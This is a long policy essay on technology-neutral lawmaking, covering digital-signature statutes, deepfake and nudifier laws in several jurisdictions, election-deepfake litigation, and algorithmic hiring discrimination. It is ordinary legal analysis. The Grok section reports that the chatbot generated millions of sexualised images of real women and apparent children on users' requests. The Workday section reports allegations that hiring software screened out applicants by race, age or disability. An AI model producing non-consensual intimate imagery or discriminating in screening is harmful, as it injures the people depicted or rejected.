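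If someone had altered the document so that its fingerprint was 5, the numbers would not match. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key, so real systems multiply prime numbers that are hundreds of digits long.

A successful check proves that the signer had the private key, but it doesn't show who the signer was. A certification authority therefore checks a person's identity and issues a certificate, signed with the authority's own private key, stating that a certain public key belongs to that person. Other authorities may vouch for the first one, in a chain that often ends at a single "root" authority. If an attacker compromises the root, nobody can trust any certificate below it. Lawyers and engineers call this arrangement a public-key infrastructure.

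### Utah's bet on certificates

Utah's governor signed the Digital Signature Act on 9 March 1995. Biddle's *Misplaced Priorities* describes it as a complex and ambitious statute that let people sign documents with legal effect by using public keys, certification authorities and online databases of certificates. Anyone who signed in another way had to rely on the general law, which was uncertain.

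Supporters of such statutes believed that certificates offered the best hope of secure messages on open networks. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation* explains that they thought the market had failed to produce certification authorities for legal reasons, so legislation had to come first. Government Technology reported a prediction that large national banks would certify keys for risky transactions and "Nick and Tony's Body Shop" would supply keys for small ones. Many states and several foreign countries followed Utah's lead.

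In these statutes, the technology was part of the basic legal definitions. In 1997, for instance, the Minnesota Legislature defined forging a digital signature partly as creating one without authorization from "the rightful holder of the private key". That definition doesn't work for a typed name, which has no key.

The Utah legislature rewrote most of its act in 1996. The legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) ended the requirement that a state agency serve as a certification authority. In 2006, the legislature repealed the whole act through *S.B. 20*, which listed 29 sections for removal, only two of which still had their 1995 wording. The bill also amended a dozen sections elsewhere in the state's laws, including ones on notaries, limited liability companies and controlled substances, partly to remove references to digital signatures.

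The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* gives two main reasons for the repeal: public-key technology had not come into wide use in Utah, and newer state and federal laws were technology-neutral. After the repeal, Utah no longer had a separate statute for digital signatures, but its notaries could still use them.

Utah's legislators had chosen cryptography that worked. Browsers already used certificates to check that websites were genuine, as they still do. But the legislators overestimated how much security people would pay for in everyday contracts. According to the United Nations, businesses were often content with a typed name because it was easy and cheap.

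Germany passed its Digital Signature Act in June 1997, as one article of a larger law on information and communication services. The United Nations groups it with Utah's act among laws that recognised only signatures made within a public-key infrastructure. That classification is a little too strict, because the German act mainly set the conditions for treating a digital signature as secure. People could use other methods unless another law required a signature that complied with the act. Germany did not generally give compliant signatures the same legal force as handwritten ones until 2001, when it replaced the act to implement a European directive. CORDIS's *Further progress needed on e-legislation* reported that Germany was the only member state to meet the directive's deadline, so having an early technology-specific law did not stop it from changing course quickly.

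### Asking what the paper was for

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Electronic Commerce in 1996. Its drafters applied functional equivalence by working out what each paper requirement achieved.

This was difficult because paper serves many purposes. UNCITRAL's guide lists eleven reasons why laws require writing, such as giving each party a copy, preserving a record and making people think before they commit themselves. Requiring an electronic document to satisfy all of them would hold it to a stricter standard than paper. A note in pencil, for example, counts as writing even though anyone can rub it out. The drafters therefore chose a minimum that all writing meets. The information must be "accessible so as to be usable for subsequent reference".

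They settled on two functions for a signature, identifying the signer and showing that the signer approved the content. The method used must do both, and it must be as reliable as is appropriate in the circumstances, which include the size of the deal, the customs of the trade and the cost of alternatives. A typed name might be enough for a regular customer's order of printer paper, but probably not for the sale of a ship.

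The drafters decided against writing a separate electronic equivalent for each kind of paper signature because doing so might tie the law to "a given state of technical development". When an UNCITRAL working group later drafted rules specifically for signatures, public-key cryptography seemed to be becoming the dominant technique, and the group accepted that it might need special attention. Even so, UNCITRAL recorded the view that the rules should not discourage other techniques. The resulting 2001 model law set criteria for reliability without requiring public keys.

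The weakness of this approach is that "as reliable as appropriate" is a standard, so someone who regrets a deal could argue that their own signature was too unreliable to bind them. A 2005 United Nations convention addressed this by also accepting any method that had in fact identified the signer and shown what they intended.

The functional tests have lasted well. In May 2026 UNCITRAL (2026) published an outline that combines its texts on electronic commerce, and the test for writing is word for word the same as in 1996. Other parts of the 1996 model law have lasted less well. Its detailed rules on acknowledging receipt of a message suited the business systems of the time, and the outline suggests there may be little need to keep them. UNCITRAL had already revised the rules on when a message counts as sent or received, to take account of the internet. None of these rules named a product,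 but the ones that most closely followed the business practice of the time needed the most revision.

### The American neutrality clause

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) took a similar approach to UNCITRAL's. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explained in its comments that a voice on an answering machine or clicking "I agree" on a website could be a signature. The test is whether the person meant to sign. UETA leaves existing law to decide who signed and whether the contract is fair. It applies only between people who have agreed, explicitly or by their conduct, to deal electronically, and it excludes wills. By about 2008, 46 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it.

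Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, known as E-SIGN, in June 2000. Under the U.S. Code's *General rule of validity*, a signature or contract in interstate or foreign commerce cannot lose its legal effect "solely because it is in electronic form". States can replace this rule with their own by adopting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) as its drafters recommended, or by writing alternative procedures. But under the U.S. Code, those alternatives must not "require, or accord greater legal status or effect to," the use of "a specific technology or technical specification".

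Under the clause, a state cannot recognise only signatures made with a public key. It also cannot accept every signature but presume that only the public-key ones are genuine, because that would give them greater legal effect. The U.S. Code places a similar limit on agencies that write regulations under the act. The clause doesn't apply to states' procurement rules, so a state can require its suppliers to use a particular system.

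UETA's drafters said they designed it to support any digital-signature law a state already had, so Utah's law probably conflicted more sharply with E-SIGN than with UETA. Where E-SIGN displaced state law, its own rule of validity applied instead, so Congress left no gap.

UETA's drafters expected computer programs to form contracts by following preset instructions, but they also foresaw programs that might "learn through experience", and left courts to interpret the act's broad definition accordingly. UNCITRAL instead wrote new rules specifically for automated systems, in a model law on automated contracting adopted in 2024. They apply whether or not the software learns. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses it, even if the result was unexpected. An optional provision protects that person from some surprises.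 For example, a buyer cannot hold a dealer to its software's offer of a new car for one dollar if the dealer could not reasonably have expected the offer and the buyer should have realised this.

### Europe's two tiers

The European Union's Directive 1999/93/EC set a technology-neutral minimum of legal effect for electronic signatures and gave one class of them stronger effect. It therefore had only two levels of legal effect, although people commonly speak of three kinds of signature.

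| Kind of signature | What it needs | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic | Data attached to or associated with other data and used to authenticate it | A court may not reject it solely because it is electronic or lacks a qualified certificate |
| Advanced | Also a unique link to the signer, a way to identify them, means under their sole control, and a way to detect later changes | The same |
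| Qualified | Also a qualified certificate and a secure device for creating the signature | It satisfies a signature requirement in the same way as handwriting |

The directive did not mention public keys in these definitions, but the United Nations observes that two-tier laws usually describe the upper tier in terms of public-key technology. An American state probably could not copy this two-tier arrangement, because E-SIGN forbids giving one technology greater legal effect.

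The main argument for the upper tier is that it provides certainty. A bank that lends €200,000 on a qualified signature knows beforehand that the signature meets the legal requirement. If the borrower just typed a name, the bank might have to persuade a court that this met the requirement. Singapore, another early adopter of two tiers, went further and made courts presume that a secure signature belongs to the person named and that they meant to sign. The borrower can still produce evidence against this, but the bank doesn't have to prove it first. People who don't need this assurance can use a cheaper kind of signature.

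This argument is good as long as the upper tier stays optional. Once other laws require qualified signatures, people lose the cheaper choice. The United Nations reports a suggestion that countries should not require upper-tier signatures for international trade and should reserve them for matters such as trusts, family law and land.

### Few people wanted the strongest signature

By 2006 all 25 member states had implemented the directive, but Out-Law News reported that the market for the upper tier, signatures backed by qualified certificates, had grown much more slowly than expected. The European Commission's review, as summarised in the European Parliament's *Electronic communication, open networks safety*, found no simple explanation but pointed to technical problems. Meanwhile, online banking was growing across the Union, and the United Nations notes that most internet banking relied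 on passwords and similar codes.

In *Electronic signatures* (2006), the European Commission hoped that governments would create demand for electronic signatures, and expected electronic identity cards and online tax returns to help. Belgium was already giving its citizens identity cards with a chip that could create digital signatures. This reduced the cost to each user, but people who had the card did not necessarily use it to sign.

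These results make it harder to blame Utah's wording for the low use of digital signatures there. Europeans could choose any kind of signature, and few of them chose the most secure kind either. But Utah's wording did make the consequences of misjudging demand worse. When demand failed to appear, Utah had to repeal a detailed statute and remove cross-references from other laws, whereas Europeans who ignored the most secure kind of signature could still use a less secure one.

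The eIDAS Regulation of 2014 replaced the directive and has applied since July 2016. It kept the two levels of legal effect and required every member state to recognise qualified signatures based on certificates from the others. It also loosened the directive's wording on control, which described a function but still implied particular equipment. The directive had required means that signers could keep under their "sole control", which many people took to mean a smart card in the signer's possession. eIDAS requires only that signers can be highly confident of controlling the use of their key, so a provider can store the key on its own server while the signer approves each use from a phone.

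A 2024 amendment tries to increase demand more directly. It requires each member state to offer, by the end of 2026, a digital identity wallet that lets people make qualified signatures free of charge, at least for non-professional purposes. This removes one obstacle, but people will still need a reason to use a qualified signature instead of typing their name.

### Naming a medium without naming a method

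UETA, like the other laws that lasted, names a medium with the word "electronic". It defines the word to cover technology with "electrical, digital, magnetic, wireless, optical, electromagnetic, or similar capabilities". The drafters admitted that optical fibre is not technically electronic, and they wanted the act to cover even biological and chemical ways of storing data. They used "electronic" because it was the most familiar word for any medium other than paper that people could later read back.

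Electronic-signature laws had to name some technology because the old requirements assumed paper. A statute saying only that a signature is valid if it shows who signed would have been more neutral, but people would have argued about whether it covered email. The word "electronic" settled that question and still let people choose how to sign. This fits Koops's advice to be as general as adequate certainty allows.

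Many commercial contracts never needed a signature or even a written document, so much of the growth in online trade could have happened under the old law and shouldn't be credited to neutral drafting. There is better evidence for a narrower benefit, which is that statutes naming the medium could cover new ways of signing without amendment. Utah's statute instead named a method that few people adopted.

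### Permission is easier to draft than prohibition

UETA and E-SIGN removed an obstacle to useful conduct, whereas most rules on harms from AI restrain conduct, so vague or over-inclusive wording can do more harm in them. If a law recognises too many kinds of electronic signature, a cautious company can refuse the ones it doesn't trust, and UETA doesn't require anyone to deal electronically. But an artist can't opt out of a criminal law that covers too many kinds of image.

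A test such as "as reliable as appropriate" would also be a poor way to define a crime. A company unsure whether an email meets the test can easily ask for a better signature, but someone unsure whether an act is criminal has to give it up or risk prosecution.

The signature laws also offer little evidence on whether a legislature should intervene over AI at all. They fixed a problem in existing law, whose references to writing cast doubt on honest electronic transactions. The wording of fraud law usually already covers someone who uses AI to defraud a pensioner, so a legislature would need some other reason for a new rule, such as a failure of enforcement.

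The drafting lesson applies most directly to upstream duties that require a technical safeguard. Suppose a legislature wants companies to mark pictures made by their image generators. It could prescribe one kind of watermark, as Utah prescribed one kind of signature. Or it could require any mark that people can reliably detect, and let a regulator list methods it will presume adequate. Companies that want certainty could use a listed method, while others could try something better and prove that it works. If people learn to remove a listed watermark, the regulator could drop it from the list without asking the legislature to rewrite the duty.

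## Did deepfakes need their own laws?

Laws against sharing intimate photographs were poorly suited to fake ones. Legislators first passed these laws mostly in the 2010s, with the aim of stopping people from posting real pictures of a former partner out of spite. In England and Wales, the offence Parliament created in 2015 did not cover a picture that was sexual only because someone had altered it or combined it with another. A student who put a classmate's face on a naked body therefore did not commit this offence, however convincing the result.

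A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording made or altered with software to show a real person doing or saying something that never happened. Mondaq's *The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* explains that every Australian state and territory already prohibited sharing intimate images without consent. Many of those offences were broad enough to include fakes, but courts had hardly tested them, and it was unclear whether the federal offence covered fakes. In the United States, victims have been able to sue in federal court over real intimate images since 2022. Whether they can sue over fakes is unsettled, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an analysis from the National Association of Attorneys General.

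Victims could try other laws, but harassment offences often require repeated conduct or conduct aimed at the victim, and the student may have posted the picture once, hoping the classmate would never find out. Defamation requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation, so it fits badly if everyone in the group chat knows the picture is fake. The classmate would also have to pay to sue someone who may be anonymous or have no money.

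So the gap was fairly narrow, and a legislature could close much of it by changing a few words in an existing offence.

### What the figures count

Nobody knows how many sexual deepfakes exist, and the published figures measure different things. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or candid pictures of women. They counted 50 members as affected, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. But only eight, all women, had manipulated sexual images live on a site. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed their biography or portrait next to a link to a "nudifying" tool, which digitally undresses the person in a photograph. For some of the rest, the researchers found only leftover search results from pages that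 may never have held an image.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the most popular nudifying websites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the European Union. These figures measure demand, but they don't show how many images were made, since a visitor may make twenty images or none.

The largest episode involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or undress them, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group checked a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up to the 4.6 million that Grok had made, so the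 estimate for children rests on about a hundred images. It counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and it did not look at the users' requests, so it could not tell how many images showed a real person who had not consented.

X limited the feature to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, and about a week later it promised to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Months later, Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reported that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

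The most careful counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse material come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts look at each item. They found 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Euronews (2026) gives an increase of "26.385 percent" since 2024 in generated abuse imagery, apparently using a period as the thousands separator. That is roughly the increase from 13 to 3,440, and the percentage is so high largely because there were so few videos in 2024. The count covers only what the analysts found, while surveys can include victims whose pictures never reached a public site. UNICEF estimated from surveys in 11 countries that someone had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children into sexual deepfakes within a year.

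All of these figures include any fakes that people would have made without AI. Such fakes are probably a small share of Grok's total, because hardly anyone would have used a photo editor to make a picture they could request in one sentence.

### Three ways to describe a fake

The Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024* (2024) replaced the doubtful federal offence. It is now a crime to send sexual material of an adult over a phone or internet service if the sender knows that the person does not consent, or is reckless about whether they do. Recklessness includes never having thought about consent. The offence covers both unaltered material and material that "has been created, or altered in any way, using technology". AI appears only in an explanatory note, as an example of such technology.

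The maximum sentence is six years, or seven if the sender also created or altered the material. As worded, the extra year seems to apply equally to a sender who took a secret photograph and one who generated a fake.

In England and Wales, Parliament rewrote the sharing offence with effect from January 2024. It now covers a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state, and the phrase "or appears to show" reversed the 2015 exclusion. Again without mentioning AI, Parliament then made it an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, even if the creator never shares it.

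But the offence was not yet in force when it was needed to deter Grok's users. Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Act including new intimate image-related offences* dates the royal assent to 19 June 2025 and the start of the offence to 6 February 2026, more than seven months later. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a law firm's note, says some people had accused the government of delay, and that the Grok controversy prompted it to act. Better drafting could not have helped, because ministers already had a suitable law and had not brought it into force.

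The United States chose a more technological definition in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act, *119th Congress Public Law 12*, defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate depiction of an identifiable person made with "software, machine learning, artificial intelligence, or any other computer-generated or technological means". The last few words make the list nearly irrelevant, because they cover photo editors as well as image generators. The stricter condition is that a reasonable person, looking at the picture as a whole, must find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction".

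| Offence | Words that bring in fakes | Is AI named? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, sending (2024) | "created, or altered in any way, using technology" | Only in a note | Making a fake and keeping it |
| England and Wales, sharing (2024) | "shows, or appears to show" | No | Making a fake and keeping it |
| England and Wales, creating (2026) | "purported intimate image" | No | Real photographs, which other offences cover |
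| United States, publishing (2025) | "digital forgery" | Yes, as one example | Fakes that a reasonable person could tell from a real picture |

Congress also wrote separate offences for authentic images and forgeries, while Australia has one offence for both. Australian prosecutors therefore don't have to prove whether an image is real, but American prosecutors have to choose which offence to charge, and that choice will get harder as fakes improve.

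NAAG points out another possible drawback of the separation. Congress treated forgeries as a distinct category in the 2025 TAKE IT DOWN Act but did not add them to the 2022 law that lets victims sue. A court could infer that the older law covers only real images. The specific wording of the 2025 act would then have narrowed the general wording of the 2022 law. Victims can't rely on the 2025 act instead, because it gives them no express right to sue.

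### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

Convicting someone does not take a picture off the internet, so the second half of the American act puts a duty on platforms that host what their users post. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to offer a way to request removal. Within 48 hours of a valid request, they must take down the picture and any identical copies they know of, as Digital Watch's *FTC begins TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement* explains. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency that enforces this duty, describes it in *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) as covering images "real or fake". A platform does not need to work out how someone made a picture before removing it, so this part of the act is technology-neutral in practice.

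*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that the removal system may reach more material than the criminal offences do. This is a serious worry because a platform that has 48 hours to decide and risks a fine will tend to remove whatever people complain about, whether or not AI is involved.

Britain has adopted a similar duty. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 requires social networks and search services to act on reports about intimate images within 48 hours. Shultz and colleagues complain that the European Union has no such fixed deadline, and that its strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most of the harm is on small, often offshore sites.

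Another gap in British law came from how the Online Safety Act 2023 classifies services, not from naming a technology. The act mainly covers services where users meet other users and services that search many websites. A chatbot that only talks to its own user, doesn't search websites and doesn't produce pornography isn't covered. The 2026 act lets ministers extend the 2023 act's duties to "AI services", though Osborne Clarke notes that this only lays the groundwork.

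### Convictions, seizures and warning letters

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty* describes his campaign of harassment through phone calls, voicemails, text messages and web posts, using both real and AI-generated images. He had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) adds that he made more than 700 images for a site dedicated to child sexual abuse material.

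A court later sentenced Strahler to 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The new act does not account for the whole sentence. Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child abuse, both of which were crimes before 2025, and the maximum for publishing a forgery of an adult is two years. The act added a conviction for the forgeries themselves. Experts told Michigan Public that cases like this are getting harder to prosecute, and most offenders will leave less evidence than Strahler, who telephoned his victims.

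The government has also acted against websites. The US Department of Justice's *United States seizes domain names* credits the act with letting officials take down CFAKE.com, which published sexual forgeries of famous women. In May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned 12 nudifying websites. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026), the warning letters accused the sites of having no process for removal requests, for which the FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation. A nudifying site could therefore comply with that duty by adding a complaints form.

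### Banning the tool

Removal duties start to work after somebody has seen the picture, whereas a ban on nudifying tools acts earlier.

Some officials have used existing law against deepfake tools. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudifying websites under California's general law against unfair business practices, and several of the sites later went offline. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, applies a mandatory standard to a wide range of apps and websites, including nudifiers. In its submission to the Productivity Commission, *Harnessing data and digital technology interim report*, the regulator says technology-specific regulation is generally "ineffective and cumbersome". It also reports that two of its eight codes and standards contain measures specific to generative AI, because the risks "necessitated" them. These positions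 are compatible because the regulator treats real and synthetic images alike when it has them removed, and names AI only when it tells suppliers what to build.

In Britain, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" that is meant to serve as a "generator of purported intimate images". The thing can be a program, a file or an online service, and the wording does not mention AI. The offence has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum sentence of three years. Directors who consent to a company's offence are guilty too. A separate offence covers generators of child abuse images and makes even possessing such a generator a crime. Its maximum sentence is five years, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

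The European Union put its ban in the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, accepts that the bans are aimed at real harms but says legislators rushed them through in a package meant to simplify the Act, even though the Act already had a procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. It also points out that European companies can still export systems that are illegal at home.

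The European ban is specific to AI, so it does not cover a non-AI photo editor. It also does not cover the student, because the ban on use binds "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Member states have to deal with those people through criminal law, and a 2024 directive on violence against women gives governments until June 2027 to make publishing such fakes an offence.

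Many of the bikini pictures from the Grok episode would also be lawful under the ban, because the regulation does not cover "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed". British law is broader, because it treats a person covered only by underwear as in an intimate state.

### General-purpose image software

Almost any good image editor can produce a fake nude, so a ban on every tool capable of it would cover Photoshop. The British offence applies only if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that someone made or supplied the tool *for use as* a generator of such images. An app that advertises undressing women easily meets that test, and a general photo editor presumably doesn't. Anyone charged also has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent. The UK government's *Crime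 and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offence more broadly than the statute does, as covering a tool that "can generate" such images.

A supplier can breach the European regulation in either of two ways. The first is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The second is to supply a general system without reasonable and adequate safeguards when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification. Suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. The supplier also has to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

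The second test was aimed at cases like Grok, which isn't a dedicated nudifier. Someone still has to decide how often a determined user must succeed before an outcome is "reproducible", and the standard for safeguards will rise with the state of the art. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, told Tech Policy Press that most providers already take such measures, so the cost to them would be minimal. That may be right for companies that run their own systems, but a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't monitor how people use it. The regulation therefore requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system.

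Some of the burden also falls on users. The regulation is meant to protect medical images, virtual fitting rooms and non-realistic art, but a filter cautious enough to satisfy a regulator may still block some of these.

### The first days of the European ban

On the morning the ban began, Mantzarlis and a colleague could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudifying websites in Germany and Italy. They tested ten sites with an AI-generated photograph to avoid undressing a real person. None blocked the image for its content, eight began the process without payment, and six produced a nude for free.

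This shows that the sites were working, but it does not quite prove that they broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the test photograph did not exist. The sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming consent. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either to see how the sites process pictures or to have a legal way to test the sites with images that volunteers donate.

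At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. A site operator who loses one supplier can run a downloaded model instead. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the only one of the ten sites that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. The article also quotes Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes. She compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

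One day is too short to judge the ban, and the European Commission did act that day. Its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced formal questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep such apps away from users. The Commission sent the questions under the Digital Services Act, so the first step in enforcing an AI-specific ban relied on a general law on online platforms. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Ireland's AI Office, which shares responsibility for the many technology companies based there, was five months old.

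The maximum fine for large companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A nudifying site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk at most €70,000, which is a weak deterrent for a business whose whole product is illegal. Losing access to app stores, payment systems and search results would probably hurt it more, and Shultz and colleagues recommend duties on the companies that provide these services.

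### Why American courts protect election deepfakes

California's attempt to regulate political deepfakes failed for a reason largely unrelated to enforcement. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of her voice. Governor Newsom said such manipulation should be illegal and signed several bills that September. AB 2839 let candidates, officials and ordinary recipients sue anyone who maliciously distributed deceptive election material that was "digitally created or modified" and looked authentic. It also required parody to carry a label in type as large as any other text in the video. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material of this kind.

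Kohls sued at once. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. The label that AB 2839 required would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video. Mendez also held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post. Congress did not face that obstacle with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because it can make exceptions to its own statutes.

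Under the First Amendment, courts presume that a "content-based" law, one that applies to speech because of its subject or message, is invalid unless the state shows that it serves a compelling interest and that nothing less restrictive would work. Speech does not lose protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a man just for falsely claiming to have won a medal. States may punish falsehoods that cause a recognised kind of harm, as in fraud and defamation, but AB 2839 also covered material likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, and most political speech about an opponent is meant to do that. Mendez thought that replies from other speakers and existing claims such as defamation were less restrictive ways to protect elections.

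California replied that its law required malice and so resembled defamation law. The state also argued that a forged recording is unlike an ordinary lie, because people believe what they seem to see and hear, and a correction may come too late. That is a good argument about a fake released two days before the vote, but it is much weaker for a law that applied for 120 days before an election, and for a parody that few viewers would take for a real advertisement.

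A technology-neutral version of California's AB 2839 would almost certainly not have survived. It would have resembled the general bans on false campaign statements that federal appeals courts struck down in Minnesota in 2014 and in Ohio in 2016. The problem was that California had singled out false speech about candidates. It also had to justify singling out digital media, since a false leaflet can mislead voters too.

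Other states' laws have had mixed results in court. A federal court blocked Hawaii's. Kohls challenged Minnesota's, but in 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block it, though it did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The judges found that the law did not put Kohls's labelled parodies at risk, and that a state legislator who sued with him had waited too long to ask for urgent relief.

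Sexual deepfakes are also speech, so laws against them must satisfy the First Amendment too. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld bans on sharing real intimate images, largely because the bans protect privacy. That reasoning fits deepfakes slightly less well, because a fake reveals nothing private. But the harm falls on one identifiable person, and the American offence covering deepfakes of adults excludes matters of public concern. A judge is also unlikely to decide that the victim could remedy the harm by responding with more speech.

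### Pictures of children who do not exist

A 1996 act banned pictures that "appear to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct, including computer-made ones. The Supreme Court struck down this ban as too broad in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court had previously allowed bans on child pornography because making it requires abusing a child, but a wholly virtual picture involves no such abuse. The Court left in place a separate ban on altered pictures of real children.

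Congress responded in 2003 by creating an offence that covers obscene depictions of child abuse whether or not the child exists. The First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity, but prosecutors have to prove that an image is obscene, which they don't have to do for a photograph of real abuse. Strahler pleaded guilty to an offence of this type. So American law could already punish many AI-made images of imaginary children, under wording that applies however an image was made. British and European law depend less on whether the child is real, and their bans on generators also cover synthetic children.

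### Which rules had to mention AI

The sharing offences needed new wording wherever the old wording required a real photograph, but they did not need to mention AI. Australia's version is the best of the three because it treats every picture alike, so prosecutors don't have to prove where a picture came from. Listing AI as an example, as Congress did, is harmless in itself, but making fakes a separate crime caused the difficulties.

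Making it an offence to create a fake is a bigger change. Cheap tools had removed the practical barriers to making fakes in private, and Britain replaced them with a legal barrier that doesn't name the tools. Removal deadlines were also new, and they work better because they apply to real and fake material alike.

The British offence shows that a law can ban a product designed to undress people without naming AI. The case for naming AI is strongest for the duty that the European Union placed on general-purpose systems, because the maker of a camera or a simple drawing program could not comply with it.

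## Do discrimination and price-fixing by software need special rules?

Laws against discrimination and price-fixing already apply to employers and landlords whatever tools they use, but it is much less clear that a job applicant or tenant could prove a breach. An applicant whom a program has marked down gets the same rejection email as other rejected applicants, and a tenant who pays too much sees only the rent. Victims of fake nudes, by contrast, often find out about them, because someone has to see the picture for it to humiliate anyone.

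### What the law already forbids

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination in hiring. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age, as when a manager throws away women's applications. It normally requires proof of intent. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the employer intended. A firm that makes its office clerks pass a weightlifting test may be liable for this, because fewer women will pass and the job involves no lifting.

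The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) says that a plaintiff in a disparate-impact case about age must show a significant effect on the protected group, a specific practice or criterion, and a causal link between them. Suppose a program forwards 200 of 1,000 younger applicants to a recruiter but only 100 of 1,000 applicants over forty. The plaintiff still has to show that the program caused the gap, and the employer can then try to justify the practice by the needs of the job.

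Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to agree on prices. Two landlords who agree to charge $2,000 for a flat break the law, but a landlord who sees a rival's advertisement and decides alone to match the price does not, even though the tenants pay the same rent. An agreement to fix prices is illegal whether the landlords make it in person or through software.

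### A hundred rejections prove very little

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's hiring software, and that every application failed. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections allegedly came within hours, which made the plaintiffs doubt that a person had read the applications.

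Mobley's rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they look, because most applications fail. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024, and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, or a 7.6% success rate. If every application had that chance, about one applicant in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But someone who applied for popular jobs and had a 2% chance each time would have a 13% chance of 100 straight rejections, even without discrimination. Mobley can't tell from his own emails whether he faced discrimination or just long odds. He needs to know how other applicants fared, and the companies hold that information.

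Removing race and age from the data doesn't rule out discrimination either. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that a program could treat this as a sign of his race. Another plaintiff argues that gaps in employment can reveal a disability. Workday responded that its technology looks only at job qualifications (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Both sides could be right, because a Morehouse degree is a qualification that can also suggest an applicant's race.

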